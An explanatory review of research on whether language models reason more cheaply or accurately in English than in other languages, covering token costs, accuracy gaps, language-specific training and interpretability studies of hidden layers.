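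By 2026, the idea that Chinese saves tokens had spread well beyond researchers. A YouTube video with more than 2.6 million views recommended Chinese prompts for coding and promised savings of 40%. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Mythbuster* using SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, a model has to find the relevant code and write a fix that passes the project's tests.

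Ren and colleagues chose 50 of the tasks and had a bilingual software engineer translate the bug reports into Chinese. Three models then worked as coding agents, able to read files and run commands over many steps. The researchers excluded runs that ended with an empty or incomplete fix. The last column below compares Chinese with English on prompt tokens per run divided by the share of tasks solved.

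| Model | Solved with English prompts | Solved with Chinese prompts | Prompt tokens per run, English | Prompt tokens per run, Chinese | Cost per solved task, Chinese relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | 33 of 50 | 24 of 39 | 298,720 | 382,974 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 of 50 | 12 of 46 | 84,347 | 91,681 | 1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 31 of 48 | 27 of 49 | 1,417,012 | 1,388,094 | 1.15 |

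MiniMax-2.7, for example, used about 453,000 prompt tokens per solved task in English and 622,000 in Chinese. Every model used more prompt tokens per solved task in Chinese, including GLM-5, which used slightly fewer tokens per run in Chinese.

But the token counts almost certainly contain an error. Multiplying MiniMax-2.7's tokens per run by the number of runs gives 14.94 million tokens in both languages. For all three models, the English and Chinese totals differ by 30 tokens or fewer. Separate runs of a coding agent wouldn't agree so closely by chance. Ren and colleagues probably divided one total for each model by the number of English runs and then by the number of Chinese runs. MiniMax-2.7's apparent 28% increase in tokens would then come entirely from dividing by 39 instead of 50.

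We therefore can't tell from the study whether Chinese prompts use more or fewer tokens. The cost ratios in the last column depend only on how many tasks each model solved: 33 against 24, 18 against 12, and 31 against 27. They would be roughly right if both languages used the same number of tokens and the excluded runs counted as failures.

Even the difference in success is uncertain. The share of tasks solved was 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points higher in English, but with about 50 tasks, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. All three gaps favor English, which makes chance somewhat less likely, but the models worked on the same tasks, so a few poor translations could have affected all three results.

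Ren and colleagues also changed only the language of the prompt and didn't tell the models which language to reason in, so a model may have read a Chinese bug report and then reasoned in English. Most of what a coding agent reads is probably code and the output of its own commands, which stay the same when the bug report is in Chinese. So even correct token counts would have been weak evidence of how efficiently models reason in Chinese.

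A smaller test in the same study measured the bug reports themselves. For 23 of them, the Chinese versions took 15% more tokens than the English ones with a tokenizer from GPT-4's generation, 2.5% more with Qwen2's and 8% fewer with an older GLM model's. But the GLM result is partly due to that tokenizer's inefficiency in English. It uses about a third more tokens than Qwen2's for the same English text, and about a fifth more for the Chinese. The ratio between the two languages is therefore a poor guide to which model will use fewer tokens overall.

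### What do questions in 43 languages cost?

*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) compared far more languages but used far fewer questions. It uses 25 multiple-choice reading and mathematics questions from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, because official translations exist in 43 languages. Claude and GPT answered each question five times at each of several reasoning-effort levels.

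At the highest effort, both models did well in every language, averaging about 96% accuracy, but costs varied much more. Claude used the fewest tokens in English. In Thai, the questions took 2.7 times as many input tokens and the responses took twice as many output tokens. Overall, Claude cost 2.2 times as much in Thai as in English and was 5.1 percentage points less accurate, so each correct answer cost about 2.3 times as much. GPT cost 1.7 times as much in Greek as in German and was 5.3 points less accurate. Both models tended to be less accurate in the more expensive languages.

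Sapenov and Savelka varied the language of the question but didn't control which language the models reasoned in, so their results don't necessarily contradict R1's savings. Claude sometimes reasoned in Russian about a question in Kazakh, then reasoned in Kazakh on another attempt at the same question. The researchers noticed only because one of them speaks both languages. GPT's reasoning was hidden, so they couldn't check which language it used.

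Across languages, the correlation between input and output tokens was 0.95 for Claude but only 0.33 for GPT. Claude may often have reasoned in the language of the question, so that its input and output needed the same proportion of extra tokens for the same content, while GPT may more often have reasoned in English or another common language. For Thai questions, Claude used 2.7 times as many input tokens and 2.0 times as many output tokens as for English ones. If it reasoned entirely in Thai, it wrote about a quarter less content than in English, which resembles the pattern in R1 and Qwen 3. It could also have produced these ratios by writing some of its reasoning in English.

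### Why do the results differ?

Whether a model saves tokens depends partly on how much unnecessary text it can cut. R1 wrote between 1,400 and 8,000 tokens on an average mathematics problem in English, and much of a long trace can consist of rechecking. On the PISA questions, even at the highest effort, Claude wrote only about 420 tokens per question and GPT about 690. A model can't easily cut enough from such short answers to make up for a token premium of 2.

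Kirouane and Petrocheilos used similar training data to teach several models to reason in Greek, then compared each with its original version, which reasoned mostly in English, on the same Greek questions. These models' tokenizers use 2.3–2.5 times as many tokens per word for Greek as for English, so reasoning in Greek saves tokens only if it takes less than half as many words.

| Model | Median tokens per trace before Greek training | After Greek training |
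|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1,788 | 586 |
| NemotronH | 681 | 638 |
| GPT-OSS | 396 | 640 |

Training Qwen3.6 to reason in Greek cut its token use by two thirds because the original model was so wordy. On almost every easy question, the original wrote at least three times as much as was typical across all the versions tested. GPT-OSS was already terse, and Greek made its traces 60% longer in tokens. Whether Greek looks efficient therefore depends on which model is tested. Greek training may also have taught the models a shorter style that they could have used in English, so Qwen3.6's saving may have little to do with Greek itself.

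A model's training can also determine which languages take more tokens. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, trained a small Qwen3 model on 20,000 English reasoning traces and tested it on AIME problems in ten languages. The model was less accurate in languages where it used more tokens (correlation −0.82), and English had one of the best combinations of low token use and high accuracy. The differences in efficiency shrank when they trained a separate model for each language on 1,000 translated traces. So English may look efficient partly because models have been trained to reason in it.

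When Barua and colleagues measured length in bytes instead of tokens, the correlation between length and accuracy also weakened, from −0.82 to −0.16. The model apparently used more tokens in the languages where it did badly mainly because its tokenizer split the text into more pieces, not because the model wrote much more. Bytes aren't a perfect measure of content either, because some scripts need more bytes per letter.

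Finally, a trace can be long because the model failed. Barua and colleagues examined wrong answers from another model, a version of Llama trained on R1's outputs, and found endless repetition in languages with little training data. Repetition raises the average token count in those languages, while giving up early lowers it, so two languages with the same average could be inefficient for opposite reasons. Only a comparison that includes failed attempts would show this.

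Zhu and Wang (2026) designed such a comparison in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* and published the plan before reporting any results. They plan to generate 240 puzzles from language-neutral descriptions, so that no language's version is by default a translation of another's, and test three open models in English and seven other languages.

For Hindi, a model would attempt each puzzle under three conditions: question and reasoning both in Hindi, question in Hindi and reasoning in English, and question in English and reasoning in Hindi. Each of the seven languages would have these three conditions, and one more would be entirely in English, for a total of 22. This design separates the effect of the reasoning language, which Ahuja and colleagues varied, from the effect of the question's language, which Sapenov and Savelka varied.

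Each model would also run under three fixed limits on trace length, bringing the total to 47,520 runs. The results would include traces in the wrong language and runs that end without an answer, so a language could not appear efficient merely because a model gave up or ignored the instruction to use it.

The fixed limits should also help show whether short traces are concise or leave out useful reasoning. If R1's Korean traces left out only unnecessary checks, a model should lose little accuracy when it has to reason equally briefly in English. If its English accuracy falls as far as its Korean accuracy did, the missing text was probably useful. But Zhu and Wang plan to use models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than R1's 671 billion, and a smaller model may need checks that a larger one can safely skip.

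## Does reasoning in English give more correct answers?

Models usually get more answers right when they reason in English. The gap tends to be a few percentage points on easy problems or in languages with plenty of training text, and much larger on hard problems or in languages with little. It also depends partly on how researchers get a model to use the other language, and it shrinks when they train the model to reason in that language.

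### How do researchers force a reasoning language?

Most open models reason in English whatever language the question is in, as *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports for several Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS models. The simplest way to change this is to tell the model which language to reason in, but models often ignore the instruction. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave such instructions to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. When they asked for French, nearly all the reasoning traces were in English. When they asked for Japanese on Japanese questions, about 80% of the traces were in Chinese and 9% were in Japanese.

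A more reliable method is to write the first words of the trace for the model, because a trace that opens in French will probably continue in French. Qi and colleagues opened each trace with "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", translated into the requested language. This raised the share of traces in the requested language from 46% to 98% on AIME problems.

Researchers can also block a model from choosing tokens outside a particular script. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports that restricting traces to Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy. Latin script covers French and Swahili as well as English, so the Latin-script result doesn't isolate the effect of English. But the improvement with Chinese script suggests that English isn't the only language that works well.

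These methods make a model write in a language but don't improve its reasoning in that language. Improving the reasoning requires further training, either on example traces in the language or through reinforcement learning that rewards the model for using it.

### How much accuracy do models lose?

Qi and colleagues built a test called XReasoning from 370 questions, each in 11 languages. The questions come from two years of the AIME, from MGSM (grade-school mathematics problems), and from GPQA (multiple-choice science questions that require expert knowledge). The researchers tested six models, first with only an instruction and then with the translated opening words added. The table shows results for the two largest models.

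| Model and test | Traces in requested language, instruction only | With opening words | Accuracy, instruction only | With opening words | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 32B, AIME | 46% | 98% | 25.5% | 17.0% | 0.67 |
| R1-distilled 32B, GPQA | 42% | 97% | 40.3% | 33.4% | 0.83 |
| R1-distilled 32B, MGSM | 94% | 99% | 70.2% | 71.7% | 1.02 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 33% | 96% | 44.8% | 29.6% | 0.66 |
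| Skywork-OR1 32B, GPQA | 33% | 95% | 53.6% | 39.8% | 0.74 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, MGSM | 83% | 99% | 75.4% | 71.9% | 0.95 |

Making the models reason in the requested language reduced their correct answers on AIME problems by about a third. Their reasoning traces would have to be about a third shorter in tokens to keep the number of tokens per correct answer the same.

These figures don't compare English directly with other languages, though. With an instruction alone, the traces were a mixture of the requested languages and the English or Chinese that the models fell back on. The averages also include requests for English and Chinese, which the models could follow without losing much accuracy. The loss for French or Swahili alone is therefore probably larger than the table shows. The MGSM rows provide little evidence either way, because the models mostly followed the instruction on those easy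 problems, so the opening words changed few traces.

In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) gave six open models questions in various languages and used both an instruction and translated opening words to force each model to reason either in English or in the language of the question. They ran each model four times on 250 MGSM problems and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, an especially hard subset of GPQA.

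On MGSM, reasoning in English was generally more accurate, and its advantage was larger for languages with little training text, such as Telugu, than for those with a lot, such as French. The gap was much larger on GPQA Diamond, translated into Danish and five Indian languages. Accuracy fell least in Danish, which has the most training text of the six. When the models reasoned in English about the translated questions, their accuracy was similar across languages, so they seem to have understood the questions well enough and lost accuracy while reasoning in the other languages.

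Difficulty recalling knowledge may partly explain why the gap is larger on harder questions. GPQA requires scientific knowledge, and a model that learned its chemistry from English text may recall it less well in Gujarati. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qi and colleagues found the largest losses on AIME problems, which require little specialist knowledge.

The other possibility is that small errors build up over a long trace. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time in English and 99.8% of the time in another language. Its chance of making no mistake over 20 steps is 98% in English and 96% in the other language, but over 300 steps it's 74% and 55%. Real models catch some of their mistakes, but they may catch fewer outside English. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count how often QwQ-32B checked its work, set subgoals, abandoned a failing approach or worked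 backwards from the goal. QwQ-32B did these things more often in English.

### What if the model misreads the question?

A model that reasons in English about a Hindi question has to translate the question first, and may mistranslate it. Saji and colleagues give the example of a question about how long a man spends writing to his three pen pals each week. Each of them sends him two five-page letters a week, he does the same in return, and each page takes him six minutes to write. Reasoning in Hindi, QwQ-32B correctly calculated 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes, or three hours. Reasoning in English, it took the Hindi to mean that he sends two letters in total, and answered two hours.

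To find out how common this is, they had GPT-4o-mini examine the wrong answers QwQ-32B gave when reasoning in English. On MGSM, it attributed the error to translation in 77% of cases for languages with little training text and 30% for languages with a lot. On GPQA Diamond, the share ranged from 33% to 44%. Human annotators agreed with its classification in 77% of 150 sampled cases, so the figures are rough.

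Translation can cause a large share of a model's errors while affecting only a small share of the questions. If a model that reasons in English gets 90% of the problems right, and translation causes 77% of its errors, then removing every translation error would raise its accuracy by at most 7.7 percentage points. Reasoning in the original language might not remove all of these errors. The judge checked only whether the English trace had lost or distorted something in the question, and a model that understands Telugu poorly could misread a Telugu question in any reasoning language.

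### Does training data explain the gap?

The usual explanation for the English advantage is that models have learned from far more English text, especially worked reasoning. Accuracy falls more in languages with less text, which fits this explanation but is only a correlation. If the explanation is right, training a model to reason in another language should narrow the gap.

A small amount of such training doesn't improve accuracy. Qi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 mathematics solutions translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then produced nearly all its traces in the requested language for Thai and Telugu, and around 80% for Japanese, but its answers became less accurate. With 250 solutions, accuracy recovered only slightly. This is weak evidence against the data explanation, because 250 examples are very few compared with the English such a model has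 already seen.

### Training a model to reason in Japanese

Jinnai went much further and compared two starting models that had seen very different amounts of Japanese. They were Qwen-3-8B and Swallow, a version of it that other researchers had trained on a large amount of additional Japanese text and then taught to follow instructions and reason in English.

The training had three stages. The model first imitated a small number of mathematics and coding traces that another model had translated into Japanese. The second stage was reinforcement learning with separate rewards for using the right format, reasoning in Japanese and answering correctly, so that the model could get some reward before it could do all three. The last stage rewarded only correct answers in exactly the right format.

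Swallow was reasoning entirely in Japanese within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen-3-8B kept reasoning in English through the same first stage and 15,000 steps of the second stage. Jinnai checked 192 of its reasoning traces after 4,000 steps and again after 15,000. Both times, only six contained any Japanese, and in all six the task called for it.

More training steps didn't help because reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same question. If every attempt is in English, none gets the language reward, so the reward can make Japanese traces more common only if the model already writes some.

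Jinnai concludes that the extra Japanese text was necessary. But Qwen-3-8B may have lacked the habit of reasoning in Japanese more than the ability. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) measured how often various models reasoned in the language of the question before any new training. Of the ten languages tested, which included Japanese, Qwen-3-8B did so in at least 2.5% of its traces only for Chinese, German and Russian. The base Qwen 3 models, which had not been through the final stages of training, consistently did some reasoning in the language of the question. So Qwen's later training, mostly on English reasoning, probably removed the Japanese traces. Swallow had also been trained on English reasoning, but its extra Japanese text may have kept it reasoning in Japanese often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

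Getting a model to reason in another language also doesn't ensure that it reasons well in it. Jinnai's finished model, CAT-Thinking, was competitive with Qwen-3-8B and Swallow on most English-language tests, where those two reasoned in English. It was worse on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath, a mathematics test. Jinnai concludes that the English reasoners remain stronger overall.

CAT-Thinking was trained to reason in Japanese, yet it did worst on Japanese questions. If Japanese traces were themselves the problem, its answers to English questions should have been worse too. Jinnai suspects the cause was the training tasks, most of which were in English because few mathematics and coding problems exist in Japanese. The model therefore had much more practice at reading an English question and reasoning about it in Japanese than at working in Japanese throughout. That would fit the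 data explanation, but Jinnai didn't train a second model on more Japanese tasks to check.

The good results are less impressive because most of the tests cut off every model after 4,096 tokens. CAT-Thinking had learned to finish within the limit because its training penalized length, while Qwen-3-8B may have been cut off before finishing hard problems. The English reasoners could well have scored better with a higher limit. A fairer comparison would have trained an English-reasoning model the same way, with the same length penalty.

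Jinnai tested whether reasoning in Japanese helps with questions about Japanese life, using everyday moral scenarios from Japan, similar scenarios translated from English, and a test of cultural bias called Jubaku.

| Test | CAT-Thinking | Swallow | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese moral scenarios | 86.7% | 88.3% | 70.8% |
| Translated English moral scenarios | 72.2% | 75.9% | 72.9% |
| Jubaku | 85.8% | 97.9% | 92.9% |

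CAT-Thinking did worse than Swallow, the model it was made from, on all three. Because it also did worse on the scenarios from English-speaking countries, Jinnai thinks the training on mathematics and code weakened its social judgment in general. Swallow and CAT-Thinking both did much better than Qwen-3-8B on the Japanese scenarios. This is probably because Swallow learned from Japanese text, since it had the advantage before anyone trained it to reason in Japanese.

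### What happens when both languages get equal training?

Jinnai's comparison can't separate the effect of the reasoning language from that of the extra training. *ReasonXL* (2026) has a similar problem. It switched two models' reasoning from English to German, French, Italian or Spanish. Training them to imitate example traces lowered their science scores by 4 to 34 points, and reinforcement learning then recovered most or all of the loss. In German and Italian, the final models matched or beat the originals overall. But the originals hadn't received the extra training, and might have improved as much with it in English.

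Dobler and colleagues trained separate copies of nine models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on automatically generated puzzles in 11 languages. They gave some copies an extra reward for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the language of the puzzle, but otherwise trained them the same way. The copies rewarded for reasoning in English scored 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher on average, depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

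These averages probably overstate how well models reason in other languages. Dobler and colleagues had to leave out any language that a model hardly ever used at the start, because training would have had almost no examples to reward, and a model's weakest languages are the most likely to be missing. The small averages also include some large losses. The smallest Gemma model scored more than 10 points higher on easy mathematics when it reasoned in English rather than in Spanish, Thai or Swahili.

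Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, ran the best-controlled test of the data explanation. They started with the base version of Qwen-3-8B and machine-translated about 500,000 English training examples into each of five languages. For each language, they trained two models on the same questions and answers, one with reasoning traces in that language and the other with traces in English. Each model trained on roughly 10 billion tokens.

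| Language of the questions | Average of five tests, reasoning in that language | Reasoning in English | AIME, reasoning in that language | Reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4% | 75.0% | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| German | 72.6% | 75.7% | 54.6% | 62.1% |
| Spanish | 72.4% | 74.3% | 56.1% | 61.3% |
| Chinese | 70.8% | 73.9% | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 70.5% | 47.7% | 59.7% |

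The gap averaged only 1.9 to 3.5 points, though it was 5 to 7 points on the AIME and 12 in Swahili. Barua and colleagues had found an AIME gap of about 19 points with the same base model and far fewer training examples. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from a lack of training in the other languages, which fits the data explanation.

The Swahili results also show how much accuracy depends on understanding the question. Lasbordes and colleagues trained another model on English questions with English traces, and it averaged 38% on the Swahili tests, compared with 70.5% for the model trained on Swahili questions with English traces. Both reasoned in English, so most of the difference presumably came from learning to read Swahili. On Swahili grade-school mathematics, the model that reasoned in Swahili scored 93.2%, and the one that reasoned in English scored 89.7%. Saji and colleagues found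 that translation caused most of the errors on easy problems like these.

The remaining gap may still be due to data. All of these models started from a base that had learned mostly from English and Chinese, and 10 billion tokens of extra training can't make up for that. The translated traces were also slightly worse than the originals, because the translating model handled them in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and lost some coherence between chunks. Or English could have a real advantage for reasoning. Ruling that out would require training a model from scratch on equal amounts of original text in two languages, which none of these researchers did.

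Lasbordes and colleagues found evidence against an advantage of English itself. They replaced the middle layers of each non-English reasoner with those of the model trained entirely in English. The combined models still wrote their traces in the other language, but the swap closed 83% to 89% of the average accuracy gap in French and German and all of it in Spanish. A model can therefore write its reasoning in French and be almost as accurate as one that writes it in English. The swap closed only 60% of the gap in Swahili and 27% in Chinese.

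Even a small gap in accuracy affects efficiency. On the AIME, the French reasoner was 89% as accurate as the English one, so it would need to use 11% fewer tokens to match its tokens per correct answer. That's unlikely because the French reasoner learned from full translations of the English traces, which tend to take more tokens.

### Do more capable models lose less?

Qi and colleagues found that larger models generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy when forced to reason in another language, and the same may be true of stronger models. *DeepSEA* (2026) tested models in Southeast Asian languages and found that reasoning in English was always at least as accurate as reasoning in the local language. English had the largest advantage in the languages with the least training text. Of the models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gap between English and the local language.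 That model dates from 2025, and the gap may be even smaller in the strongest models of late 2026. Claude and GPT, for example, both averaged about 96% across 43 languages on the PISA questions that Sapenov and Savelka used.

Neither result proves that these models reason equally well in every language. The PISA questions are easy, so a model could score about the same in every language even if it reasons better in some. A model whose reasoning is hidden could also work out the answer in English and then explain it in Thai, and a researcher who saw only the explanation would conclude that it had reasoned in Thai.

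Reasoning in a language other than English may also lower scores only slightly when a question doesn't need much reasoning. *MET* (2026) reports that a small Qwen 3 model without any special training scored about 2.2 points lower on average when forced to reason about moral dilemmas in the user's language.

### Could several languages work better than one?

Even if English is the best single language, a model might solve problems in other languages that it misses in English. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* with three models of about 70 billion parameters. They asked each GPQA question in 17 languages, then compared pass@17 with the score from asking 17 times in English, either in the same words or in paraphrases. Using many languages raised pass@17 by nearly 10 points, to around 90%, although a single attempt was right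 only about 45% of the time.

This gain may be smaller than it looks, because GPQA questions have only four options. Seventeen random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time, and four would include it 68% of the time, which is more than the 66% that Qwen2.5-72B achieved with four attempts in English. Anything that makes a model's answers more varied will raise pass@k on such a test, whether or not the model reasons better. Gao and colleagues also found gains on MGSM, where answers are numbers and lucky guesses are rare, but a single attempt was already right about 90% of the time.

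The bigger problem is choosing among the answers. Suppose a model answers B in English and Spanish, C in Thai and A in Korean, and the right answer is A. This counts as a success under pass@4, but a user who doesn't know the answer has no reason to trust the Korean attempt over the other three.

The obvious solution is to take the most common answer. Gao and colleagues did this, and the next table shows their results, averaged over random choices of four English attempts or four languages.

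| Model | pass@4, English only | pass@4, four languages | Majority vote, English only | Majority vote, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9% | 70.0% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4% | 70.2% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 74.3% | 75.5% | 62.9% | 60.0% |

With four languages, pass@4 went up and voting accuracy went down for all three models. Adding more languages made voting less accurate. The extra correct answers tend to come from one or two languages on questions where most of the others are wrong, so the correct answers are outvoted.

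Gao and colleagues also had each model judge its own answers in pairs and took the answer that won overall. The R1-distilled model was the only one for which this gave several languages an advantage over English. Both the language and the correctness of an answer influenced the judges. Llama picked the French answer 42% of the time when that answer was right and 38% when it was wrong. It picked the Swahili answer 11% of the time when that answer was right and 15% when it was wrong.

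A higher ceiling is more useful when a program can check the answers. A coding agent could attempt a fix in several languages and keep whichever one passes the tests. Every attempt uses tokens, so the relevant comparison is with English attempts that use the same total number of tokens. Gao and colleagues compared equal numbers of attempts, and attempts in most other languages would use more tokens.

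Variety is also valuable when a question has no single right answer. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026), four models answered 100 open-ended questions 15 times each. The models reasoned in one of 15 languages but always gave the final answer in English. Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 distinct answers per question when it reasoned in English, 5.4 on average in other languages and 6.2 in Hebrew. A judge rated the quality of its answers at 96.8 out of 100 when it reasoned in English and 95.8 on average in the other languages. Someone looking for story ideas might accept slightly lower quality for more variety, but on a mathematics problem most of the additional answers would be wrong.

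## What language do a model's hidden layers use?

If a model works in English internally whatever language it writes in, it has to translate every step when it reasons in Korean. If its middle layers favor no language, the choice of reasoning language should matter much less. Researchers look at the hidden states of earlier layers to find out which is true.

### How the logit lens works

To choose a token, a model compares the last layer's hidden state with a fixed list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Call the hidden state h and the list for a token t u(t). The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives the token's score (its "logit"), written u(t) · h. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

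probability of t = e^(u(t) · h) / the sum of e^(u(s) · h) over every token s

A token that scores 3 points higher than another is about 20 times as probable, since e³ is about 20. The logit lens applies the same formula to a hidden state from an earlier layer, which is possible because hidden states have the same length in every layer.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the lens to look for English inside Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. About 90% of Llama-2's training text is English and 0.13% is Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left its translation blank. The last layer correctly ranked 花 first. In the middle layers, the most probable token was "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

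To repeat this with many words, they chose 139 that are each a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could read both probabilities directly. They found three phases across the 80 layers of the largest Llama-2 model.

| Layers | Language of the most probable tokens | Uncertainty about the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | None | 14 bits, like a choice among 16,000 equally likely tokens |
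| 41–70 | English | 1–2 bits, like a choice among two to four |
| 71–80 | Chinese | Low |

It appears that a model's early layers join tokens into words and larger units of meaning, the middle layers work out the concept to express, and the last layers turn that concept into a word in the output language.

Finding "flower" in the middle layers doesn't prove that the model translated "fleur" into English. Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely each hidden state lines up with the lists of numbers that represent the vocabulary's tokens, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. The hidden states scored about 20% until layer 70 and about 30% at the end. So most of a middle layer's hidden state has no direct effect on the lens's prediction, and could hold other information, such as the context or the target language. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent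 concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model learned mostly from English.

The distinction matters because translating through English can lose information. French has an informal "tu" and a formal "vous", and Chinese has a similar pair, but English has only "you". A model that literally translated French into English first would lose the difference, while one whose concept was merely close to "you" could keep it.

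### The case for an English-shaped space

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that English plays a larger part. They had four open models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the earlier layers. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before it wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Grammatical words such as "du" and "le" didn't appear in English first. This is evidence against the idea that the models compose a full English sentence and then translate it, since that sentence would include grammatical words too.

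The share of Mandarin words that passed through English was 71% for Gemma 2, 69% for Mixtral, 55% for Llama 3.1 and 41% for Aya-23, a model trained on 23 languages. The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret, because some words in the other languages, such as the Dutch "water", are spelled the same in English. Schut and colleagues suggest that training on more languages makes models rely less on English, and that larger models may also rely on it less. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Aya-23 relied on English least despite having half as many parameters as Llama 3.1.

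An English word could appear in the middle layers without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, Schut and colleagues used steering, which means adding a list of numbers to the hidden state while the model runs. For example, subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love" gives a steering vector that pushes the model towards writing about love:

new h = h + strength × (h for "love" − h for "hate")

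The researchers made vectors for 72 target words from sentences in each language, and counted an attempt as a success if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. For example, a vector made from English sentences about animals would tend to produce a Dutch sentence about animals more reliably than one made from Dutch sentences.

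Schut and colleagues argue that if concepts were the same in every language, vectors from every language would work equally well. That would follow only if the model extracted each concept equally clearly from every language. A model trained on little Dutch may extract a vaguer version of the same concept from Dutch sentences, which would make the vector weaker. The English vectors also steered Dutch sentences, so the two languages must have something in common inside the model.

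Other results in the same study support this reading. Vectors for the same concept were fairly similar across languages. When the researchers blended the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in two languages, the model could still name the capital, although it tended to answer in English. English seems to have a special status in these models, but it may be the default language for expressing a concept rather than the form in which the model represents it.

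### The case for a shared space

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found more direct evidence of shared concepts. Its researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognizable concepts, and trace how some features activate others. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active in all three languages. These features activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

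The researchers checked this by suppressing the features for opposites while the model ran and activating features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question, whether English, French or Chinese. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. These experiments are stronger evidence than the logit lens because they show that the features affect the answer and that features found in English have the same effect in Chinese.

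The researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. English also had an advantage in this model, because the features for largeness were linked more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

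Sharing between languages seems to increase as models improve. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in 20 open models. They looked for neurons, defined as single rows or columns of a model's parameters, that noticeably changed the model's output when switched off. They tested this on text in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. Often fewer than 1% of neurons qualified. Neurons that qualified in all six languages counted as shared.

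The ratio of shared neurons to the rest rose with each generation of a model family, along with scores on multilingual tests (correlation 0.92 within families). The shared neurons also became more important. In the older Qwen1.5 models, removing shared neurons did about as much damage per neuron as removing the others. In Qwen2.5, removing shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage, while removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference.

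Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought, but they measured damage by how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. A neuron could be essential for that in every language because it keeps the whole network working, even if it plays no part in reasoning. They also define sharing strictly. A neuron that qualifies in five languages but not in Swahili counts as exclusive to each of the five, so the true amount of sharing may be higher.

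### Is English special, or just common?

Most of these models learned mainly from English, so their middle layers might favor whichever language dominated their training. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* with three models of the same size, two of which had learned from a lot of Japanese. One of the three, Swallow, was built on Llama 2 and is an earlier version than the one Jinnai used. They applied the logit lens to 166 words as the models produced them in Japanese, French and Chinese.

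| Model | Training text | Middle layers, Japanese answers | French answers | Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2's, then 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese | English and Japanese | Mostly English, some Japanese | Mostly English, some Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mostly Japanese | More English | More Japanese |

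Languages other than English can also appear in the middle layers. LLM-jp's middle layers favored English when the answer was in French and Japanese when it was in Chinese, which suggests that a model with two main languages uses the one closer to the output language. Swallow didn't always follow this pattern. When it translated between French and Chinese, Japanese was more probable in its middle layers for French answers than for Chinese ones.

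A language's share of the training text isn't the only thing that matters. Swallow had seen about 20 times as much English as Japanese, counting Llama 2's original training, yet Japanese still appeared in its middle layers. The Japanese text came last in training, and later training may have more influence.

The models' vocabularies may also explain some of the difference. Zhong and colleagues calculated the probability of a word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a word made of two tokens, each with a probability of 50%, would get a probability of 25%. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, Swallow's has about 43,000 and LLM-jp's about 97,000. If the extra entries include more whole Japanese words, Japanese would look more probable in Swallow and LLM-jp even if their hidden states were no more Japanese than Llama 2's.

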